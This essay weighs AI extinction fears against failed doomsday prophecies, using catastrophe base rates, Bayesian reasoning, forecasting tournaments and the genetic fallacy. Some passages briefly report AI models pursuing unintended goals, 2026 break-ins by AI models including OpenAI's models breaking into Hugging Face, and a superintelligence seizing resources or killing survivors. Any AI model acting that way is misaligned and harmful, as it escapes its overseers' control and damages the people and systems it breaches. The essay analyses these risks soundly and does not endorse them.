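Mass death does leave records, so researchers can measure the danger directly, without counting predictions. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 17 events since 230 BC that killed at least 1 percent of humanity in under a decade. The table lists some of them.

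| Event | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 27.2% |
| Plague of Justinian, 541–549 | 14.9% |
| An Lushan Rebellion in China, 755–763 | 4.6% |
| Second World War | 3.1% |
| Spanish flu, 1918–1920 | 2.2% |
| Great Bengal famine, 1769–1773 | 1.2% |
| First World War | 1.1% |

Eleven of the 17 happened after 1500, a rate of about 2 percent a year, or two per century. Only the two plagues killed more than a tenth of humanity, and both came before 1500. Steinhardt estimated the rate of such events by fitting a curve on which a disaster ten times as deadly is ten times as rare. The curve gives 0.2 percent a year, or about 5 percent over 25 years. Laplace's rule gives nearly the same answer if each of the roughly 520 years since 1500 counts as a trial in which no such event occurred. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though the alternative prior in the earlier table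 would halve the rule's answer.

The figures are rough because historians disagree about medieval death tolls and the lists contain suspiciously few disasters from periods with poor records. In the published version of the study, *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt also notes that catastrophes have been markedly rarer since the 1950s, which he attributes to better food supplies and American power. He thinks the improvement in food may last but is less confident that the peace will.

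These rates show that mass death is not practically impossible, though lists of failed prophecies can easily give that impression. Disasters that kill at least one person in a hundred have struck about twice a century, usually without anyone having predicted the date.

The rates can't be extended to extinction. If Steinhardt's curve continued all the way to the death of everyone, it would give 0.02 percent a year, or 1 in 5,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues showed that humanity would be very unlikely to have survived 200,000 years at such a rate, so the curve must fall more steeply before that point. Steinhardt does not extend it that far. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* follows an earlier study by the same author, which fitted 111 types of curve to deaths in wars since 1816 and got astronomically low yearly probabilities that a war would wipe out humanity. The paper repeats the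 exercise with data going back to 1400. Those results depend on how the curves behave far beyond any war that has happened, and wars fought with muskets and artillery provide little information about new weapons.

Steinhardt thinks AI will add about 10 percentage points to the 5 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity within 25 years, because AI systems can copy themselves, adapt and coordinate, much like the germs and armies behind past disasters. This addition is his own judgement and doesn't come from the historical rates. He also grants that no earlier technology directly caused a catastrophe on this scale, which should lower the estimate for AI.

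### What a false alarm changes

People usually draw a simpler lesson from failed predictions, which is that they can stop listening. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, shows how far this is justified:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(warning if danger) / P(warning if no danger)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99. The prior odds are the odds before the warning, and the posterior odds are those after it. P stands for probability, and the fraction is how often people warn about real dangers divided by how often they warn about harmless things.

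Suppose 1 new technology in 100 is dangerous, and people raise the alarm about 95 percent of the dangerous ones. The value of a warning as evidence then depends on how many harmless technologies also cause alarm.

| Harmless technologies that cause alarm | Fraction in Bayes' rule | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 49% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 9% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2% |
| 95% | 1 | 1% |

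In the last row, people raise the alarm about nearly everything, so a warning carries no information. The chance of danger stays at 1 percent, as it was before the warning, rather than dropping to zero. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast is useless for detecting fires, but a house with that alarm is no less likely to burn down than a house with none.

A warning should lower the probability below the prior only if people are less likely to give one when the danger is real than when it isn't. That could happen if, for example, a company hid its real hazards and publicised imaginary ones. But if AI companies talk about the apocalypse merely as advertising, as Paris Marx believes, they would presumably do so whether or not it was coming, and a listener should ignore that talk and keep the prior.

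Observation selection affects only one of the two rates in the fraction. Survivors can find every false alarm about extinction and so measure how often people warn when nothing follows, but nobody could collect the cases needed to measure how often people would warn before a real extinction. The record is therefore good evidence that people readily predict extinction when none is coming. Somebody has predicted the end of the world in practically every generation, so the mere fact that somebody is predicting it now shouldn't change anyone's mind.

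How informative a warning is also depends on who gives it. If someone has already announced six wrong dates for the end of the world, his next announcement is worthless as evidence. If a safety engineer works at a plant for twenty years without complaint, then resigns and says it will explode, the warning is much more informative, because engineers rarely do that when the plant is safe.

The world's survival past 200 predicted dates for its end also lowers the prior, but the predictions add nothing to that evidence. The world would have survived the same years if nobody had predicted anything. Estimates like that of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues already take this survival into account, so counting the failed predictions as well would use the same evidence twice.

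A forecaster's reliability is therefore a separate question from how likely the danger is. If Camping had announced that an asteroid would hit the Earth the following March, his record would have been an excellent reason to disregard him, but the chance of an impact would still have been whatever astronomers' measurements implied. Estimating the chance that AI will cause extinction likewise requires evidence about AI and a prior that doesn't come from a list of failed prophets.

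### The 2022 tournament

The participants in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament had to find such a prior and commit to a number. Freitas-Groff notes research suggesting that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. The superforecasters had built their record mostly on questions about politics and economics. The median forecasts in the table come from Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

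| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes by 2100 at 0.0043 percent, well within the limits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had calculated from the historical record. Their figure for AI was almost 90 times higher, and about five times their figure for nuclear weapons. So even the more sceptical group, whose members are known for respecting base rates, did not treat AI as just another doomsday prediction, although they still put the chance that it would cause extinction this century at less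 than 1 in 250.

Their teams wrote down their arguments. Those who gave low numbers thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also made the outside-view argument that people who forecast advanced AI have a poor track record. Those who gave high numbers replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

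Much of the disagreement was about whether very capable AI would arrive at all. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, exists by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2 percent to 6 percent among the experts.

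Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The fifth of each group who did this best gave much lower risks of extinction by AI, with medians of 0.088 percent for superforecasters and 0.24 percent for experts. These results would support the sceptics if people who are good at guessing others' opinions are also good at forecasting the distant future, but there is little evidence that they are. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting one another, which may only mean that they know one another well.

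The two groups spent four months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, and neither persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this makes more sense if the participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, with little fear of soon being embarrassed, than if they were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

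The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, because it usually also includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Both groups' views changed little after long discussion.

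### Checking the forecasters

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including several about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group had given for the AI results that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
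| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, the product of the ratios in each row. But like Camping's dates, they aren't independent. A single mistake, underestimating how fast language models would improve, could explain all four. In that case, the results favour the experts' view by more like 2 or 4 to 1.

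The experts' advantage did not extend to the other subjects. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too hopeful about climate technology, the experts more so. They expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that predicted no change. The formula did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. Although it scores well on rare disasters, it is a poor guide to how likely they are, because it would give the same answer in the last year before an extinction as in any other.

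People who did well on the 38 short-term questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than people who did badly. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but this result gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38 percent because of their general skill, or the experts' 3 percent because they were less wrong about mathematics tests.

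If AI is advancing faster than the tournament's superforecasters and experts expected, their forecasts that assume AGI by 2070 are more relevant than those that leave its arrival open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on a large panel expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that AGI exists. A superforecaster who accepted that date but kept the rest of their 2022 reasoning should raise their estimate from about 0.2 percent most of the way to 1 percent, and an expert should go from 2 percent most of the way to 6.

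The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the same panel's answers to questions about mass death, collected in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the rapid scenario, the experts put the chance of so many deaths from any cause at 15 percent. Steinhardt's historical rate, which takes no account of AI, implies about 14 percent over the same period. The experts must therefore believe either that the other dangers have become much smaller since the time of the great plagues or that the historical rate was too high. The calm since the 1950s gives some support to the first belief,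 but 70 years without such an event is weak evidence because these events happen only once in five centuries.

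## Whether AI extinction claims belong with the failed predictions

The failed predictions of Miller, Camping and Ehrlich count against fears of AI only if the claim about AI is the same kind of prediction (premise 3). Critics usually defend this premise by pointing to resemblances. Many of these resemblances are real, and scholars of religion were describing them years before most people had heard of AI risk.

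### Parallels with religious prophecy

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. Believers felt alienated in the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same elements in popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In these books, people are stuck in bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Machines soon become far more intelligent than humans, who copy their minds into computers and live forever. Powerful enough computers bring back the dead by simulating them. Evolution takes the place of God, and Moravec and Kurzweil think the outcome is inevitable.

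In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci compares this story with attitudes in Japan. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Robots had a place in Japanese religious life without a story about an apocalypse. Geraci concludes that a society's religion shapes the stories it tells about machines. He doesn't conclude that Moravec and Kurzweil are wrong, and says their promises matter for public debate "whether or not they are plausible".

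In 2012 the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner made a similar comparison between Kurzweil and the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey, who had suggested in 1970 that the last days could arrive within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. Lindsey expected God to remake the universe, and Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread through it, but both expected the change within a generation and in stages that people could know in advance. Cole-Turner noted that when such a schedule runs out, believers tend to revise the details and keep the faith. He left open whether the same would happen with Kurzweil's schedule.

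These scholars wrote mostly about hopes. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) also considered the fear of extinction, asking whether AI would lead to the violent end of humans or make them like gods. Their symposium grew out of a 2018 conference in Bedford, England, held on land that the Panacea Society, a millenarian group, had believed to be the Garden of Eden.

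Four features come up repeatedly when scholars and critics compare AI fears with prophecy:

1. The end is near.
2. It will be total.
3. The alternatives are ruin and paradise.
4. A small group understands what is coming, and most people don't.

All four fit at least some of the people who fear extinction by AI. The third fits Yudkowsky. According to Landau-Taylor in Palladium, he thinks an AI whose goals exactly matched human goals would create a permanent utopia.

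But the extinction claim lacks two things that were central to Geraci's comparison, the rescue of believers and a fixed divine plan. Miller and Dorothy Martin expected such a rescue, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect to die with everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares also think people can still prevent the disaster. Kurzweil's optimism is therefore closer to religious prophecy than the fear of extinction is.

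A claim can also follow the religious pattern without mentioning God. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, points out that revolutionary socialism and fascism made millennial promises while claiming to rest on science, the nation or the state. He thinks millennial thinking can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a catastrophic risk, or to become fatalistic about it. He recommends learning to recognise these biases and separate them from well-grounded estimates, which is more useful than rejecting a claim just because it resembles a religious prophecy.

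### How a technological apocalypse becomes popular

Landau-Taylor puts AI in a different family. He thinks millenarian movements only "rhyme a little bit" with modern fears, because their members expected Christ to perfect the world, whereas modern doomsayers expect technology to destroy it. He dates popular belief in a technological apocalypse to the years just after the First World War. Victorian intellectuals had worried that coal would run out and take industry with it, but the public had hardly noticed. He argues that the fears that did catch on all followed much the same course:

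1. Thinkers describe something that would destroy civilisation or humanity if it went far enough. Their logic is usually sound. Some amount of global warming would kill everyone, for instance, even if 5 °C would not.
2. Some of them argue in public that it could happen within a decade or two. These arguments are looser, though the careful authors state their assumptions and call the result a model or an illustration.
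3. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the qualifications.
4. The public waits twenty or thirty years and then drifts away, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

Landau-Taylor argues that people err in the second step, when they leap from "possible" to "soon". He says the idea that superhuman machines would be dangerous is old, and was already the plot of the play *R.U.R.* in 1920. In his view, Yudkowsky and his allies added intellectual authority for the claim that such machines are coming soon. He thinks the evidence for this claim is poor. One of his examples is a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated when AI would transform the world. To simplify the analysis, the report assumed a path of development that Cotra herself called "relatively unrealistic". Landau-Taylor writes that without such assumptions, all that remains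 is a group of experts who feel that the end is near.

This objection was stronger in 2020 than it is now. AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors, and in the 2022 tournament both the superforecasters and the experts expected slower progress than occurred. But someone who predicts extinction soon has to show both that superintelligence is coming soon and that it would kill everyone. Rapid progress in mathematics supports the first claim but provides very little evidence about the second. If the argument still makes a leap, it is now mostly in concluding that a powerful AI would be deadly.

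The pattern fits the famines predicted in *The Population Bomb* well, but it fits the fear of nuclear war less well. That fear lasted about four decades, and Landau-Taylor himself attributes the decline of interest in nuclear winter mainly to the end of the Cold War and to campaigns for disarmament. People had good reason to worry less once the two sides were less likely to fight, which is different from losing patience with a danger that was never real.

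Landau-Taylor concedes at the end that technology has become more destructive over time, and that it could destroy civilisation in five years or in five hundred. He therefore tells readers to evaluate predictions "on their technical merits". Anyone who follows this advice has to give up premise 4, at least until they have examined the case for AI risk, because accepting premise 4 means deciding in advance that nothing in that case could matter much.

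### Yudkowsky's reply to taw

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky answered taw's argument about failed beliefs in a new world. He began with a case in which the outside view clearly works. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They told researchers that they had also finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past. Their forecast would have been much better if they had ignored their plans and repeated that answer.

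Yudkowsky thinks it is safe to forecast the result for the new essay from the earlier ones alone, because there are many of them, they resemble the new one as closely as they resemble one another, and the same habits probably determine the result each time. He compares the forecast to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

People disagree about which reference class superhuman AI belongs to, a kind of dispute Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis". taw grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which grew much faster than what came before. Hanson used the doubling times of these four to estimate that the next economy would double in size every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the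 origin of life and the origin of human intelligence, and would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on as before will look foolish.

taw had already noticed the problem. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, posted on 25 November 2009, six weeks before the argument about new worlds, taw admitted that a person who thought hard enough could find plausible classes "leading to any conclusion you desire". The only way out that taw could see was for people to agree on the class in advance, as they can when they forecast the cost of public works.

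Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes, even if this produced only "weak, vague predictions", such as that some AI would eventually improve itself very fast. In the comments, Hanson said it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion, and Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually didn't. Hanson also reasonably pointed out that causal reasoning relies on long chains of inference and on abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and he wanted to know how well earlier forecasts using those abstractions had done.

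Yudkowsky was right that taw's figure of zero tells us little, because beliefs about heaven and beliefs about software are not samples from the same population. But refuting that figure didn't give Yudkowsky an estimate of his own. His 2025 book with Soares makes a strong and specific claim, and a method that he defended for its modesty can't support that much confidence without a lot of further evidence.

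### Which resemblances matter

A feature that AI extinction claims share with failed predictions of the end of the world should count as a relevant similarity only if it helps explain why those predictions failed. Any two predictions are alike in some ways and different in others, so a longer list of similarities or differences doesn't settle whether they belong together. If a building firm's kitchens run late because it takes on too many jobs, its workload is relevant to whether the next kitchen will be late, but the colour of its vans isn't, even if the same vans were at every late job.

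Every end-of-world prediction whose date has passed has failed, whether a prophet or a physicist made it, so statistics can't show which features explain the failures. Finding those features requires examining what went wrong in each case and checking whether warnings that proved right had them too.

William Miller's prediction and AI extinction claims both present a choice between ruin and paradise, but this similarity doesn't show that the AI claims are wrong. Miller was wrong because the book of Daniel doesn't contain a timetable for the end of the world, and he would have been just as wrong if he had promised his followers nothing. The hope of paradise may help explain why people accepted his weak argument, which is a reason to check the argument about AI carefully.

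It also doesn't matter much that a small group claims to know about the danger. Molina and Rowland were two chemists warning about a profitable industry, and they were right about CFCs. Dorothy Martin's problem was that nobody else could check the messages she claimed to receive. The arguments about AI are public, and critics such as Barnett and colleagues have examined them in detail.

A disaster is less likely to happen within ten years than within a hundred, and Ehrlich and C. P. Snow both went wrong partly by allowing so little time. This counts against anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within a few years, but not against the undated claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A near date isn't a weakness if there is a good reason for it, as there was with the Y2K bug.

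The claim that everyone would die also matters, because secular forecasters have often overestimated how far a disaster would spread. Baldwin did this with bombers, as did the people who thought fallout from any nuclear war would reach everyone. To cause extinction, an AI would have to kill even people in remote places, which forecasters who gave low estimates in the 2022 tournament thought would be extremely hard. People who fear AI can answer that a superintelligence, unlike fallout, could look for survivors or take over the land and energy they need. This would make extinction easier to explain, if the AI were as powerful as they expect.

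The same test applies to the differences that defenders of the AI claim point to, one of which is method. Calculations from the Bible failed because the numbers had nothing to do with the predicted event, while the argument about AI starts from how engineers train real systems. Some critics reject this contrast. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, quotes one speaker as saying that believers in AI doom make up a mechanism when someone asks for one, and that this resembles the birth of a religion. This criticism is unfair to the early steps of the argument, since researchers can observe models pursuing goals that nobody intended. It is fairer about the last step, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would kill everyone and offer a story about it as an illustration. A causal argument can also be wrong, and both Ehrlich and *The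 Limits to Growth* offered one.

Defenders also point out that some of the people warning about AI are building it, whereas Camping had no part in bringing about the rapture. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who are trying to build very powerful AI, signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hubinger was working at Anthropic when he gave his estimate in September 2026. Lack of expertise helps explain some past failures. Ehrlich, a biologist who studied butterflies, overlooked what plant breeders already knew about wheat. But Richard Garwin knew as much about hydrogen bombs as anyone and still seems to have badly overestimated the risk of nuclear terrorism, which depended on terrorists as well as on physics. AI developers are likewise better placed to predict what their systems will soon be able to do than how governments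 and the public will react.

The last difference is whether people revise a forecast when they get new evidence. The followers of Miller and Camping got no evidence about their dates until the dates arrived. Joshua Mhlakela changed his date, but only because it had passed. Cotra's report gave a median date of about 2050 for AI that transforms the world, and two years later she changed it to about 2040, partly because progress had been faster than she expected.

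Some scholars see less of a difference. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, write that AI equal to human intelligence always seems to be in the future, and that AI can therefore be viewed as a millenarian project. Geraci notes in *Religion among Robots* (2024) that people have been predicting the imminent arrival of human-level AI since the middle of the twentieth century. But AI systems have become far more capable in that time, whereas there was no visible sign that the Second Coming was closer in 1975 than in 1844.

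Evidence corrects forecasts of extinction much less than it corrects forecasts of AI progress. Landau-Taylor reports that Yudkowsky refuses to give dates, so a year without catastrophe can't count against him. It is also hard to say what a researcher could observe in today's models that would make Yudkowsky much less worried about superintelligence. His claim shares this weakness with failed prophecies.

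### Religious, nuclear, resource and AI claims compared

| | Religious | Nuclear | Resources and population | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | Scripture or visions | Physics, and judgements about governments | Trends and models of growth | Arguments about how AI systems learn, and trends in what they can do |
| Mechanism | An act of God | War, then blast, fallout or soot | Demand outgrows supply | A superintelligence pursues goals that its makers did not intend |
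| Date | Often an exact day | Ten to fifty years, or none | Usually decades | None, or a range of years |
| Stated probability | Usually certainty | From under 1% to certainty | Rarely a number | Often 10% or more, up to near-certainty |
| Feedback from evidence | None before the date | Tests, close calls and climate models, but no full nuclear war | Yearly figures for harvests, prices and births | Tests of existing AI, but none of superintelligence |
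| Reason for failure | The method had no connection with the event | War did not come, and extinction is untested | People adapted | Not yet tested |

The probabilities in the AI column are less precise than they look. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that there is no standard method for calculating them, and that "doom" can mean extinction, a collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control.

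AI extinction claims are closer to the secular predictions than to the religious ones in almost every row. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares evangelical Christians, climate scientists and people worried about AI by whether each group has data and a record of accurate predictions. Climate scientists meet this standard. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and 10 got the rate about right. The essay argues that AI researchers don't meet it, because they have repeatedly promised too much. It therefore objects to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, which are 10 percent for AI and 0.1 percent for climate change.

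These are good questions, because a lack of data and a bad record help explain past failures. But the essay compares forecasts of temperature with forecasts of extinction. In AI, the nearest equivalent of temperature is how capable systems become, and recent forecasts of that have tended to be too low. In climate, the nearest equivalent of extinction by AI is social collapse caused by warming, and none of the dated predictions of climate catastrophe that Rode and Fischbeck collected had come true on time. Neither field has yet shown that it can predict what a physical or technical change will do to humanity.

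Among the secular cases, Szilard's warning about a cobalt bomb may be the closest match, since it also concerned a machine that nobody had built. The main difference is that a cobalt bomb would have been useless to any government that wanted to survive a war, while superintelligence would be enormously valuable to whoever could control it, and several companies are trying to build it.

The AI claim also resembles von Foerster's doomsday equation, in which population growth sped up as the population grew. Many people who fear AI expect a similar feedback loop, with AI systems designing better AI systems faster and faster. A shortage of chips or electricity, slow experiments or new laws could slow self-improving AI, much as smaller families slowed the growth that von Foerster had extrapolated. This resemblance passes the test and is a good reason to doubt forecasts that depend on AI improving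 itself without interruption.

It isn't clear whether people will have as long to respond to AI as they had to respond to shortages. If dangerous behaviour first appears in systems that people can still switch off, engineers and governments will have a chance to correct it, much as farmers and oil drillers had a chance to relieve shortages. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 were failures of this kind, since people survived and could study them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure to come from a system too powerful to stop, which would leave no time to adapt. Small failures in weak systems can't rule that out, but each gives engineers something to fix before stronger systems arrive.

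Comparing AI extinction claims with secular predictions instead of religious ones removes most of the critics' evidence. Only six of the 181 expired predictions on Wikipedia's list were clearly secular, and so few failures would barely change a low starting estimate. The secular record also includes untested claims about nuclear war and correct warnings about smaller harms.

Defenders of the AI claim can easily explain how they differ from Camping, who had no evidence. They have more trouble explaining how they differ from Ehrlich or Sagan, who were scientists with causal arguments and still got important predictions wrong. Premise 3 is therefore true only in the limited sense that the AI claim shares particular weaknesses with particular secular forecasts, chiefly the assumptions that the harm will reach everyone and that people won't respond in time. A critic who wants to use those failed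 forecasts against the case for AI extinction has to show that it repeats one of these mistakes.

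## Whether judging a claim by its ancestry is a fallacy

When critics compare them with Harold Camping or Paul Ehrlich, people who fear AI reply that where a belief comes from has nothing to do with whether it is true. They say that critics who dismiss AI risk as the latest prediction of apocalypse are committing the genetic fallacy, which the philosopher Frank Scalambrino, in *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), defines as arguing for a conclusion "based solely on origin".

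LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives a clear case. A friend is explaining a senator's reasons for redrawing political districts and mentions that the senator got the idea from a dream. You answer that there must be something wrong with the senator's reasons. But the dream only explains how the senator thought of the new boundaries. Whether they are fair depends on things like where the voters live.

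People can make the same mistake in favour of a claim. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician whose position on gun control costs her campaign money. Her courage is admirable, but it doesn't make her position right. Similarly, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is good evidence that he means what he says about AI and a reason to listen to him, but it doesn't fill any gap in the argument.

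Yudkowsky and Soares's argument rests on premises such as the claim that training can't give a superintelligence exactly the goals its makers intended. None of these premises is about the people who believe the argument. Its likeness to religion may explain why it appeals to people, but a critic who wants to show that the conclusion is false has to find a flaw in a premise or in the reasoning. This reply is correct, but it fully answers only the crudest argument that critics make from the claim's ancestry.

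### "They want the world to end"

The crudest argument is that believers want an apocalypse, so there won't be one. The website HumanProgress comes close to making it when it calls Yudkowsky a "doomsday cultist" and compares him with Ehrlich. A reader who concludes from this that AI is safe commits the genetic fallacy.

Klement explains that wishful thinking is an unreliable way to form beliefs, meaning it produces false ones about as readily as true ones. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by shaking a magic eight-ball will still be right half the time. You can conclude that a belief is false because of its source only if the source is "anti-reliable", producing false beliefs much more often than true ones.

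Critics could call prophecy anti-reliable, since some 200 predicted dates have passed without the world ending. Klement accepts that trusting an astrologer's very detailed predictions may be an anti-reliable method. But such predictions fail mainly because they are so detailed. Anyone who picks an exact day for the end of the world will almost certainly be wrong, whether or not they want it to end. A critic can fairly object that extinction by AI is unlikely because so many separate things would have to happen first. That objection is about the claim itself, and would be just as strong if everyone who believed the claim hated the idea of extinction.

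HumanProgress also asks how long the world would have to survive before Yudkowsky admitted he was wrong. This is a better question, and it has nothing to do with motives.

### Debunking arguments

More careful critics say that people would believe in a coming apocalypse whether or not one was coming. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, illustrates it with a book about events on a distant planet. You believe the book until you learn that its author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any distant planet. The argument for giving up your belief has three steps:

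1. Events on the planet had no influence on what you believe about them.
2. If so, your belief is unjustified.
3. Your belief is therefore unjustified.

Korman stresses that this doesn't show that the belief is false. By sheer chance, the planet might be just as the novelist described it.

*Debunking Debunking* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2023) gives the example of Carlos, who hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. Carlos then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. The grade is no longer evidence that Bob is a good student, but he may still be one. Philosophers call what Carlos learned an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief. A rebutting defeater, such as the news that Bob failed all his other classes, is a reason to think the belief is false.

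A critic can't debunk the fear of AI just by pointing out that no AI catastrophe caused it. Next year's eclipses haven't caused anyone's beliefs either, and astronomers are still right to expect them. Showing that a belief began badly isn't enough either. Bourget and Mendelovici imagine a girl called Gabby who has never seen a Gala apple when a random cosmic event gives her an unshakeable belief that ripe ones are red. She later sees plenty of red Gala apples. When she learns about the cosmic event, she has no reason to doubt her belief, because her evidence doesn't depend on that event. Similarly, someone who first feared AI because of a film may have found better reasons since.

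Bourget and Mendelovici therefore test the reasons for a belief instead of its history. A reason loses its force when you learn that it is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if the belief is false. This is the same condition under which a warning carries no information in Bayes' rule. Reasons for expecting extinction by AI do very differently on this test:

- **Many people feel that the end is near.** People have felt this in practically every generation, so the feeling is worthless as evidence.
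- **AI models pursue goals that nobody intended.** Researchers observe this in tests, and no longing for the apocalypse could have made OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face. This reason survives, though people disagree about how much it supports a prediction of extinction.
- **A superintelligence would be able and inclined to kill everyone.** Nobody can test this yet, so people rely on their own judgement, which temperament and culture can easily influence. Debunking is most effective here.

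A debunker also has to be right about why people hold the belief. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* (Egeland 2022) argues that debunking arguments generally have a valid form, and that their success depends on the particular causal explanation. Landau-Taylor's account of how apocalypse stories spread may explain why the public believes them. It is a less convincing explanation of why researchers at AI companies do, because they have strong financial reasons to think their products are safe.

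Some philosophers think the genetic fallacy is hardly a fallacy. Maarten Boudry argues in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that a belief's origin is irrelevant only if there is rock-solid independent evidence for it. Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer, and the tobacco industry later used this history to argue against smoking bans. The history doesn't matter, because the evidence about smoking is now overwhelming. But if a friend who suffers from delusions of persecution says that the CIA is tapping his phone, his illness is a good reason to doubt him, even though the CIA could be listening.

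The case for AI extinction is far less solid than the case against smoking, so by Boudry's standard its origins are relevant. Yudkowsky accepts much the same principle in *The Genetic Fallacy*. His example of an irrelevant origin is the dream in which the chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene, which experiments have since confirmed. Yudkowsky writes that when the evidence is less clear, people do need to consider where an idea came from. He adds that they should look at any technical arguments before speculating about motives.

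### Arguments of this kind have failed before

Critics can leave out motives and say that similar arguments have always failed. This is induction from a record, and it is no more a fallacy than expecting a builder who is always late to be late again. But one more fact can overturn an inductive conclusion. Klement gives the example of a man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store. Most such men buy something, so he probably will too. If you then notice that he is wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol, you should change your mind, even though the record of men in suits hasn't changed.

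*Memetic Judo #1* calls the argument from failed predictions technically valid but weak, and describes it as a rule of thumb for people who have not yet looked at the evidence. "Valid" here means reasonable, since an inductive argument does not guarantee its conclusion as a logically valid one does. It is right to use the argument as such a rule of thumb. Someone who has heard only that a group in California expects the world to end should assume that the group is wrong.

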